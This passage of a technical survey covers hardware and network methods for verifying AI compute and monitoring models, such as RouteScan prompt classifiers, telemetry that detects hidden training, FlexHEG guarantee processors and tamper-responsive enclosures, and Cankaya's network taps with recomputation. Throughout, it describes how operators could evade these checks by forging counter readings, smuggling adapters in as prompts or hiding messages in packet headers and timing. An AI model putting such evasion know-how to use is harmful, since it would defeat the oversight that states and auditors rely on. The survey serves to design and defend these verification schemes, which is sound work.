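where pₑ is expert e's share of the work. If four experts handle 5, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, the effective number is 3.4, and if they share the work equally, it is 4. RouteScan keeps the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across datasets and passes them to a linear classifier, which works much like a probe.

At two bytes per count, OLMoE's counts take up 2 KB for a whole prompt. The residual stream for a 1,000-token prompt would take up 66 MB across all 16 layers.

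Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of workstation GPU. For each harmful prompt, they wrote a harmless version with the same phrasing but without the dangerous words. They trained the classifier on some datasets of harmful prompts and tested it on another. The AUC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999, and accuracy from 85% to 98%. They also tested two of the models on prompts disguised by two methods that the classifier hadn't seen in training. The AUC was at least 0.954, although accuracy fell to 85% in the worst case.

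These results are good for so little data, but about half of the test prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in 1,000 on a public service were harmful, and the classifier caught all the harmful prompts but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. A regulator could use the classifier to choose conversations for closer study, but hardly as proof of a violation.

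The counts reveal fairly little of the text. Lv and colleagues trained an attack model to reconstruct medical prompts from them, and it recovered no exact names, dates or diagnoses. The counts still weakly indicated whether a prompt was about cancer, with an AUC of about 0.75.

RouteScan is less suitable for a verifier who suspects the operator, because Lv and colleagues assume that the operator collects the data and reports them honestly. Their thread counts come from Nvidia's profiling software, Nsight, not from a separate device. Nvidia blocks Nsight tools in confidential mode, and a GPU in the development mode meant for debugging fails attestation. The method also needs a separate kernel for each expert, but fast serving programs often fuse a layer's experts into one kernel, which would hide the individual counts.

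### Checking what kind of work a chip does

Other counters can reveal that a GPU has run an unexpected program. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recorded counts of instructions and memory operations during trusted runs, then looked for deviations from them. It ran a small marker program before and after each kernel to show the kernel's boundaries in the record. On two Nvidia GPUs, the method detected four kinds of attack, in the best cases without misses or false alarms.

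Existing counters, however, sample too slowly to show short kernels in detail, and reading them slows the GPU. They can also leak information about other users' work, so software access to them is often disabled. Almusaddar and colleagues propose moving the check into the GPU's own circuits, which increases running time by 4.6% on average. They assume the attacker is an outsider who can't alter the counters, so their result doesn't directly apply to an operator who controls the machine.

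In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using only nine coarse readings taken once a second: how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Training is hard to disguise partly because its backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and uses energy accordingly.

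Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Excluding attackers who knew how it worked, the classifier recognized an average of 95.2% of training under disguises it hadn't seen before. Attackers with that knowledge escaped an earlier version up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of their attacks, the classifier detected 43 to 87% of runs that used other attacks of the same kind.

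This classifier would mainly help check that an activation export is complete. It could expose a chip that the operator has declared as serving users but is using for training. It could not find an undeclared conversation, because all conversations are inference and the readings don't show what they are about.

The 98.2% figure also holds only if the counter readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the driver could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitoring program, signatures that prevent the operator from replaying old readings, and secure boot for the program. They did not build this hardware.

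## A security processor on the accelerator's data path: the FlexHEG design

A card that reads an accelerator's memory from outside gets its data through switches, drivers and buses that the operator can alter. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would avoid this by placing a small trusted processor on the accelerator's data path and sealing both inside one enclosure. The idea comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it with him for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

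In Dalrymple's original version, every chip would enforce rules agreed between states, contain no software bugs, resist all tampering and report nothing to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't achieve this. A chip can't distinguish between someone searching a program for flaws to repair and someone searching for flaws to exploit, so some information has to reach people who can judge the context. Their design therefore also lets the owner send others signed statements about what the chip has done. That change could allow activation exports, although they mention activations only as one of several intermediate results whose origin the hardware could record.

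### How the parts work together

The guarantee processor runs the checks and signs the results. The technical part of the study, by Petrie and Aarne, proposes making it open source and much simpler than an accelerator, so that outsiders can audit it without learning a chip designer's trade secrets. It needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and storage for months of logs. Ideally, it would be as powerful as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (groups of cores) on a Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat a small share of the accelerator's work as a check.

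The interlock is the component on the data path. All data and instructions enter the accelerator through it, and the guarantee processor can read the interlock's buffer. The verifier can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box and doesn't need to trust its firmware. In Nvidia's confidential mode, by contrast, the evidence about the GPU comes from closed firmware inside the GPU.

The signed statements build on records that Petrie and colleagues call receipts. A receipt describes which data went into a computation, what the accelerator did with them and what came out. When one accelerator passes a result to another, the receipt goes with it, and the next guarantee processor adds its own receipt. The processors can later reduce the chain of receipts to a single claim, for example that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the details.

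### What the interlock would see

The number of activations passing through an interlock depends on how the operator divides the model. Suppose eight GPUs share every layer of the 80-layer model from the earlier example. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step, and after each step the GPUs add up their partial results over NVLink. An interlock on NVLink would therefore receive 160 complete sums per token, each 16 KB. At 10,000 tokens per second, that comes to 26 GB/s, a small part of the link's capacity.

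In the simplest arrangement, each sum is what the step adds to the residual stream, and the GPUs do that addition internally. To recover the residual stream, the guarantee processor would have to keep a running total for each token:

residual stream after layer L = token's embedding + outputs of all steps up to layer L

It would also have to round after each addition in the same way as the GPU to get exactly the same numbers.

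An interlock on the network receives much less data. If four machines each hold 20 consecutive layers, only the residual stream after layers 20, 40 and 60 crosses the network, at 0.16 GB/s per boundary, so a probe trained on layer 30 would have no input. If the whole model fits on one server, the network carries only prompts and answers in normal operation, not activations.

Some ways of serving models send more data over the network. When a mixture-of-experts model's experts are on different machines, each token's activations travel to the selected experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Some services process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another, so they send the stored attention keys and values for all layers across the network.

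Even if the interlock receives all the activations, they arrive as unlabelled bytes. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator's software declare each operation as it happens, including which block of memory it reads, what it computes and where the result goes. The guarantee processor would check random parts of these declarations. A probe could use them to identify the packets that contain a given layer's output.

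Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels per second and that each declaration takes 1 KB, which gives 10 KB/s. The kernel rate looks far too low for a chatbot. At 100 steps per second, with 80 layers and at least four kernels per layer, each GPU in the example would run at least 32,000 kernels per second and produce at least 32 MB/s of declarations. Each step repeats nearly the same sequence of kernels, so the software could probably compress the log a great deal, but the guarantee processor would still have to keep up with the operations.

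### Where to put it

Petrie and Aarne consider placements for the security processor from the accelerator's die to the network card. The bandwidth figures below are for an H100, except the network card's, which is for a recent model that handles 800 gigabits per second.

| Placement | Activations it could read | Bandwidth to keep up with | Whose help it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the die or a chiplet beside it | Those on the memory bus or chip-to-chip links, depending on the wiring | 900 GB/s to 3 TB/s | Accelerator designer |
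| In the HBM stacks | Those that the GPU writes to HBM | 3 TB/s across all stacks | Memory manufacturer |
| Relay or switch between accelerators | Those that accelerators exchange | 900 GB/s per accelerator | Accelerator designer |
| Network card | Those that cross between machines, plus what it can read from HBM by DMA | 100 GB/s | Card maker and data center operator |

No interlock in the table could read attention scores that fused kernels never write out, and a tap between the GPU's cache and HBM might also miss the residual stream. Forzani (2026) designed a tap at that point in a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*. The tap monitors data moving from the cache to memory for a short authenticated message, but it doesn't capture activations. It is invisible to the operating system and the running model. Forzani verified the circuit design on two GPU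 designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU.

GPUs generally spread neighboring addresses over several HBM stacks, so a processor in one stack would probably hold only pieces of each activation vector.

Nvidia's GPUs already contain general-purpose processors on the die, reportedly 10 to 40 small cores per chip. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which has access to the memory controllers. A firmware update could in principle turn one of these cores into a guarantee processor, which would have good access to activations and require no new hardware. But Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the firmware, and auditors would find a core inside a proprietary chip harder to check than a separate, open one.

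Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising component for outsiders to modify, partly because recent models already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. The large cloud companies would still have to replace their own network management and encryption systems, which Petrie and Aarne call possible but costly. This placement depends least on Nvidia, but it also gives access to the fewest activations, which is a serious drawback for exporting them. To read more of them, the card would have to use DMA, and those reads would have the same weaknesses as any other PCIe read.

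### What encryption would cost

Data that leave the enclosure need encryption, so that nobody outside can read or change them. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM, a standard method of authenticated encryption. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as many, for a total of 75. Since an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, the share of its capacity needed is

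share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Encrypted traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.48% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10^14 | 11.4% |

Petrie and Aarne give these as roughly 0.5%, 3% and 11%. Their formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but their result matches the correct figure of 128 GB/s. An enclosure that contains both the die and its HBM would not need the 11% option, because traffic between them stays inside.

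These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The H100 reaches that speed in matrix multiplication, and its matrix units can't run AES, so the percentages mainly indicate how much circuitry and energy a dedicated encryption unit would need, not how much users' work would slow down.

The delay could be small because AES-GCM produces a stream of secret numbers that doesn't depend on the data. The circuit can compute that stream in advance and combine it with the data as they arrive.

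If the interlock is too slow to process everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a secret random selection of blocks. Every block carries what looks like an authentication code, but only some are real, and the receiver checks a random share of the real ones. If the receiver checks 1% of all blocks, an attacker who alters one block has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while one who alters 300 has about a 5% chance. This version no longer hides the data, so anyone on the link could read the activations.

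To set up the encryption, the operator first declares which devices may exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends the encrypted key to the permitted recipients. A verifier's machine could be one of those recipients and so receive the activations that accelerators normally exchange, though Petrie and Aarne don't suggest this use. Because all recipients of a device's data share one key, the verifier, or anyone who broke into its machine, could forge data that appeared to come from the accelerator. To counter forgery, Petrie and Aarne propose that each device occasionally sign a hash of its earlier transmissions with a private key that no other device holds.

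### A probe that releases only a verdict

With a guarantee processor, the activations might not have to leave the enclosure at all. Petrie and colleagues describe tests of a model in which only the final result comes out, and receipts that show a deployed model ran with particular safeguards. Running an activation probe in the same way is an extension of their proposal, and it could work as follows:

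1. The operator and the verifier approve the probe's program. The verifier supplies the probe's vector w in encrypted form, and only the guarantee processor can decrypt it.
2. As the model's weights enter the accelerator, the guarantee processor hashes them and compares the result with the hash of the declared model.
3. While the model handles a request, the guarantee processor copies the chosen layer's activations from the interlock and computes w·a + b for each token.
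4. When the answer leaves through the interlock, the guarantee processor signs a verdict together with the time, a serial number and hashes of the weights and the answer.
5. The operator forwards the signed verdict, and the guarantee processor deletes the activations.

Such a processor could easily do the arithmetic for a linear probe on all 80 layers, which takes 1.3 million operations per token, or 13 billion per second in the example. Each of the H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors can perform about 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the probe would need well under 1% of the computing power Petrie and Aarne want. Getting 13 GB/s of activations into the processor is probably harder.

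The main advantage over the earlier designs is that the activations and the answer both pass through the same device. An operator who answers users with a retrained model has to load that model's weights through the interlock, where they fail the hash check. Serial numbers reveal missing verdicts, and the guarantee processor could also block any answer that lacks a verdict. The operator could still use chips without an interlock. Petrie and colleagues would address this by registering powerful chips and monitoring the factories that make them.

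Small changes to a model are harder to exclude. Developers often retrain a model by making an adapter, a file of perhaps 300 MB that modifies the original weights. Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting training operations would require an audited explanation or a long delay for outside data, except in small amounts. But a chatbot has to accept prompts that no auditor has seen. At four bytes per token, a chatbot receiving 10,000 tokens per second takes in 40 KB/s, so a whole adapter disguised as prompts could arrive in about two hours. The guarantee processor would have to detect the undeclared operations that unpack and apply the adapter.

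That depends on the random checks. To check a matrix product, the guarantee processor can recompute a few of its entries, each of which takes 8,192 multiplications at the example's width. This is likely to detect an operator who falsifies a large share of the entries, but not one who changes a handful. Freivalds' test checks the whole product at once and might be better if it can tolerate rounding errors. Both methods need the weights and intermediate values, which the guarantee processor may have to read from HBM by DMA. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for the operator to construct a consistent false record by falsifying those readings but not the network traffic.

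A secret probe is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the design. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad requires that no authority be able to use the hardware to watch the owner covertly, whatever firmware updates come later. He would let the rules include some confidential data for evaluations. But an operator who can read the probe's program but not its weights w can't tell what the probe detects. A government could replace a probe for bioweapons requests with one for political opinions without changing the program.

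The update procedure could partly address this problem. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to accept new firmware only if a set number of named parties have signed it, for example three out of five. The same rule could apply to w, so that several independent parties would have to examine the probe and its training examples before the hardware accepted it.

### The enclosure and its weak points

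Petrie and Aarne distinguish between enclosures that record tampering and enclosures that respond to it. Seals, cameras and sensors that record tampering are enough if inspectors visit and the verifier only wants evidence of past work. The enclosure has to respond if the hardware must prevent forbidden work or protect secrets. For activation export, the most important response is to erase the signing key so that the chip can no longer issue valid verdicts.

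One kind of sensor is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance or capacitance, and a circuit detects this within milliseconds. The device can also derive its secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. That method needs no battery, but each measurement may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

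Some tamper responses permanently disable the chip, for instance by setting thousands of tiny one-way switches inside it. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports trials of a destructive response on an Nvidia P100. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact. The trials covered only the destructive component, and combining it with tamper sensors remains future work.

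Secure enclosures already exist for small devices that store cryptographic keys. At the time of the study, four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry to or through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed liquid loop inside the enclosure with a heat exchanger at the boundary.

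The FlexHEG designers concede that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, a problem O'Gara and colleagues also leave open, and that the cost of defeating each one is hard to estimate. They argue that this cost only has to be high enough to deter most violators. If each device has its own key, an operator who wants to hide work on 1% of 10,000 accelerators has to open 100 enclosures. Inspectors who examined 300 devices at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been opened, assuming the seals reliably show the damage.

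Maintenance makes the seals harder to rely on. During a 54-day training run on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have roughly ten hardware faults a year. Smaller enclosures would need opening less often, but they have to fit each accelerator more closely. Another option is to put spare accelerators in a large enclosure and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the GPUs, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. For repairs that can't wait, they propose access rules to prevent anyone from using a technician's visit to hide tampering.

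### Fear of backdoors

A state might suspect that a rival had built a weakness into the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think existing open designs may be adequate for the guarantee processor after an international review in which the designers justify every choice. They are less confident about enclosures, which may need a new joint design, because physical defenses are a less established science than cryptography and are harder to verify mathematically.

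A factory could deviate from a published design, so Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing them with the design. They also consider FPGAs, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot.

States that can't agree on one design could use two. Aarne and Petrie imagine two blocs that each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. All data passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other, to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost, which they don't think would rule out the approach.

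Redundancy should suit an activation probe. Two processors that apply the same integer arithmetic to the same activations get identical scores, so the scores can be compared exactly, without the tolerance needed when two different GPUs run a model. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor report a different score. Three processors with a majority vote would prevent that, if the states could agree on who supplies the third. States that do not trust any processor inside the machines could instead check the traffic of a whole cluster, as *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.

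### Prototypes and time to deployment

No published prototype appears to combine a guarantee processor, an interlock and a secure enclosure. The one prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution, which may reveal the type of work but not the activations. A team says in a PL Network directory entry that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised philanthropic seed funding. The entry includes no design or test results.

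Commercial confidential computing is growing beyond single servers. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor, reports that confidential computing support for existing Grace Blackwell systems, including 72-GPU racks, was announced on October 21, 2026. Customers must build and secure the host's operating system and all other software themselves, so a verifier would have more of the operator's code to examine than with a protected virtual machine. Such a system is still not a FlexHEG, because the verifier must trust the accelerator's own security features.

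Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ordinary accelerators in frontier development, from when a manufacturer starts active work. Adding it to all leading designs might take 1 to 4 years. The older generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose its usefulness at the frontier, a figure they take from an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute. A manufacturer that started in late 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The 2.7-to-3.9-year figure depends on the world's stock of computing power continuing to grow as fast as before. If growth slows, older chips will stay useful for longer.

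Retrofits could be much faster. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or replacement component could be ready in 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate, and a basic tamper-evident enclosure in 1 to 3 years. They describe a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years before integration, mostly for the guarantee processor and the system that records and checks operations.

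An essay for the think tank IFP, written by one of the study's authors, proposes a smaller program of about $30 million over three years. The program would aim to build a prototype that works in a realistic environment, then leave production to industry. The essay argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology by themselves because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

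Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because data centers built between 2025 and 2030 may still be in use when AI becomes much more powerful. They estimated that a retrofit project begun in late 2026 would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, so only work already under way could meet the 2027 target.

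## Network taps and recomputing activations in a trusted facility

A verifier could leave the accelerators unmodified, record what enters and leaves the cluster, and later recompute the activations on machines it trusts. No device would have to read an accelerator's memory or export anything from it. Sealing trusted hardware around every accelerator instead would take years and require help from chip manufacturers.

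### Why text can stand in for activations

In a language model that reads from left to right, the activation of token t at layer L is

a(t, L) = F_L(W, x₁, …, x_t)

where W stands for the weights, x₁ to x_t are the tokens up to that point, and F_L is the computation in the first L layers. Once the text exists, the temperature and random seed no longer matter, and honest machines differ only by rounding errors, for which TOPLOC and DiFR set tolerances.

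A token takes up four bytes, while its residual stream across 80 layers takes up 1.3 MB, about 330,000 times as much. A hash of the text also commits the operator to the activations at every layer, so a verifier can decide months later which layer to probe.

The record has to include everything the model read. Many services add hidden instructions to a user's prompt, and reasoning models write long passages that the user never sees. If this text stays inside the cluster, a tap at the edge doesn't record it. The operator would have to supply it later, and the verifier would need evidence that it is the original, such as a hash handed over when the text was produced. The operator could also regenerate the hidden reasoning from the random seed, but only if the second run matches the first exactly, since one different token can change all those after it.

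### From the tap to the disclosure

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete system of this kind for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya assumes that each state has the best hackers in the world and the help of all its domestic companies. The operator may want to run forbidden work in secret, and the verifier may want to steal the operator's weights. Cankaya aims for a system that fits existing hardware, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

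The system works in six steps:

1. Network taps on the links between the servers and the outside world copy everything that passes. Each tap hashes the data in groups of packets.
2. The hashes leave over an optical fiber, which a splitter divides so that the operator and the verifier receive the same signal. The verifier gets nothing else.
3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent only hashes. It keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
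4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation environment in the operator's building.
5. The operator supplies the matching plaintext and the details needed to repeat the work. Computers in the environment check the plaintext against the hashes, reassemble the requests and run the model again.
6. The computers screen the work for violations and compare their results. If they agree, a disclosure in a format fixed in advance goes to both sides.

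The taps are deliberately simple. They have fixed circuits, run no software and don't interpret the data, so there is little for a hacker to attack. They also can't separate one request from the next. All the complicated processing happens in the evaluation environment, which handles only the sample and doesn't have to keep up with live traffic.

An audit can also end without a disclosure. If the operator can't supply plaintext that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. A rerun that gives different results may point to undeclared work, false information about the settings or a technical fault. If the computers in the environment produce different outputs, they release nothing and the mismatch triggers an investigation. The verifier could rig its equipment to cause such failures and leak one bit about the operator's data each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures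 to tolerate.

### How rival computers replace a trusted chip

Every digital device in this system has a manufacturer that one side may distrust. Cankaya points out that researchers have built malicious circuits by altering only the chemical doping of a chip, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In three decades of work on nuclear arms control, researchers haven't produced any jointly trusted electronics beyond very simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends that the field stop trying to build a complex processor that both sides trust.

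The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster for the evaluation environment, with hardware and software from different sources. All three clusters receive the same inputs, and a result is released only if all three outputs match. If the verifier rigged its cluster to hide part of the weights in the output, the operator's cluster would produce a different output and block the release. The verifier's cluster would likewise block the release if the operator rigged its own cluster to approve forbidden work. To cheat, either party would therefore have to compromise hardware supplied by the other.

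Both sides still rely on the fibers between the clusters, but they can inspect those. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, with no circuits that could hide anything. The verifier's equipment might still signal through tiny variations in its light. To prevent this, the operator converts the outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the message is unchanged.

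Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to secure fully. Cankaya would therefore have a simple trusted computer direct an untrusted accelerator. The trusted computer keeps the operator's claim, for example an activation vector, and sends the accelerator only the inputs, so the accelerator can produce a matching result only by doing the calculation.

This check needs a recorded activation for comparison. If the original run saved none, a compromised accelerator could return activations that look harmless to a probe. Comparing the text helps little when the accelerator processes a whole answer in one pass, because it receives the answer as part of its input. Cankaya suggests that the operator's manifest include a compressed activation vector from the last token of each answer. A fingerprint like DiFR's could therefore be useful even if nobody exports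 full activations. The three clusters can also compare their activations with one another.

Even without tampering, two machines may produce different results because they round differently. Cankaya argues that a second machine can reproduce the original rounding exactly if the operator avoids calculations whose order varies by chance and records its weights, hardware, software, batch sizes and the way it split the model across chips. Only the batch size changes while the service runs, so the operator has to log just one number per step. Cankaya has written software that imitates the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small model, but hasn't optimized it for speed. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times the computation. Imitating only the order of additions may take much less, but the amount needed for a frontier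 model is unknown. Without exact agreement, a probe score close to the threshold could raise an alarm on one cluster and not on another, which would block the release.

### The Oxford gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper in April. Cankaya is its lead author and the sole author of the system overview, so the two aren't independent support for the approach.

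The gateway sits at the edge of the data center, between the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes it to the servers, so it handles requests and answers in plaintext. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the ciphertext, and the operator stores the keys so that the evaluation environment can decrypt the traffic later.

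The gateway hashes the contents of each packet and rewrites parts of the header, the information that directs the packet to its destination, because a computer could otherwise hide messages there. If the computer opened 1,000 connections per second and chose port number 5000 or 5001 for each, it could send about 10 MB a day. The gateway replaces these parts of the header with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side first commits to a number and then reveals it, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

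Packet timing could also carry a message, so the gateway collects packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, for instance every 10 milliseconds. It doesn't timestamp the hashes, because information could be hidden in the last digits of a timestamp. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives, and the splitter makes the arrival time practically the same for both.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the required speed for a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and the service sends every token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, the outgoing traffic is

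100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s

or 320 gigabits per second. They calculate that twelve hashing circuits on one mid-range FPGA could handle about 410 gigabits per second and would take up 13% of the chip. The FPGA costs about $4,000.

Storing a year of this traffic takes about 1,260 petabytes, which would cost roughly €22.5 million in hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the data is the wrapper around each token. If every packet had a separate hash, the verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes a year.

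Hashing each packet separately would also expose the text. If a packet contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possible packets and find the match. A specialized chip can compute about 5 × 10^20 hashes in a month, enough to try every combination of three tokens. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the chip can try about half of the seven-token combinations. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens together or hashing around 100 packets at a time.

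So far, Cankaya and colleagues have built a simulation in Python that handles 39 megabits per second, about 1/8,000 of the rate the example requires. They expect a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a hardware demonstration. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but it was a modified commercial switch that one party had to trust.

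### Auditing last month's requests

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often users of a public chatbot asked for help with bioweapons last month. The service runs in pods of 200 accelerators, each pod behind its own tap. The auditor wants scores from a probe on layer 40 for 3,000 requests, averaging 1,000 tokens each, including the answers. Neither design includes a probe, but the evaluation environment can run any program that both sides accept.

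The auditor starts with a list of hashes and their arrival times. It picks 3,000 hashes at random and, for each one, asks for the next request that began after it. If it instead took the answers that the chosen hashes cover, it would get too many long ones, because a long answer spans more hashes.

The operator now has to open all the traffic between the start of each chosen request and the end of its answer, because other users' data are mixed in with that request's data. At the Oxford paper's rates, a pod sends 80 MB per second. If each answer takes ten seconds, that is 0.8 GB per request, or 2.4 TB for the whole sample. With a single gateway for 100,000 GPUs, each answer would require 400 GB. The clusters need the other users' data only to check the hashes.

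Each cluster reassembles the chosen requests, checks the weights against the hash of the declared model and runs the text through that model. The sample contains three million tokens. The server in the earlier example generates 10,000 tokens per second, and DiFR estimates that checking is three to five times as fast as generating, so that server could process the sample in one to two minutes. Reproducing the original rounding exactly would take longer.

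The clusters also use the random seeds to check whether the declared model would have chosen the tokens in the answers. This check gives the design an advantage over exporting activations, because the tap recorded the answers that users actually received. If the operator secretly served a retrained model, the declared model would choose different tokens at some points, which would reveal the substitution unless the retraining was too slight to show up in the sample. The operator also can't leave a conversation out of the record, because the tap has already committed the operator to every packet.

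The clusters then average each request's probe scores, count how many averages exceed the threshold, and release that count, which is at most 3,000 and so fits in 12 bits. If three of the 3,000 requests exceed the threshold, the auditor can estimate that the probe would flag 0.1% of last month's requests, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.3%.

| Stage | What the auditor learns | What the operator learns |
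|---|---|---|
| During the month | Number and timing of hashes, which show roughly how busy the service was | The same |
| During the audit | Whether the plaintext and the reruns passed | Which traffic the auditor chose |
| At the end | Number of alarms | Number of alarms, and possibly the probe |

The probe is hard to keep secret from the operator. In Cankaya's design, the operator may watch everything the verifier sends into the environment, and one of the three clusters belongs to the operator. Encryption could hide the probe on its way in, but the operator's cluster would have to decrypt it, and only the sealed room would then keep that cluster from passing the probe on.

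Revealing the probe does less harm here than in live monitoring, because the model has already produced its answers when the auditor chooses the probe. The operator can't retrain last month's model to evade the probe, though it could use what it learns to train the next model.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* arranges the available methods in six layers. A full version of any one layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, and the others provide backup.

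| Layer | Evidence | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic versions exist, but fixing insecure designs could mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers | Partly possible to retrofit. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Analog sensors with recomputation | Power use and similar readings, plus reruns of declared work | Possible to retrofit, but needs sensors, trusted clusters and further research |
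| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Ready to implement, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple and with precedents, but staff may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | In use today, with unclear effectiveness |

Keeping the margins of error small could require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of devices. One device per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

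The system overview and the Oxford gateway each provide parts of two layers. They use network taps to collect evidence, and the evaluation environment does the recomputation that the table lists under analog sensors. But the taps are farther from the chips than *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends. It predicts that distant taps will miss so much that they may only supplement recomputation, whereas Cankaya thinks they can be the main source of evidence because the results of hidden work have to leave the cluster to be useful. The usefulness of a distant tap therefore depends on what an operator can achieve with work whose results stay inside the cluster or leave by a route the tap doesn't cover.

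### What the taps miss, and the designers' replies

The evaluation environment needs the model's weights to recompute the activations, and one of its clusters belongs to the verifier. Cankaya acknowledges that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The proposed defense is to keep the environment in the operator's building, so that even encrypted weights never leave the building. The environment could be as small as three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data center. However, every monitored data center would then need its own environment, and each one adds another place where secrets could leak.

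*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers shared clusters elsewhere. The verifier would supply and run the computers, while the operator would control the room around them, limit the data leaving the computers and search staff on the way out. This needs fewer facilities but requires moving the model weights to the shared cluster.

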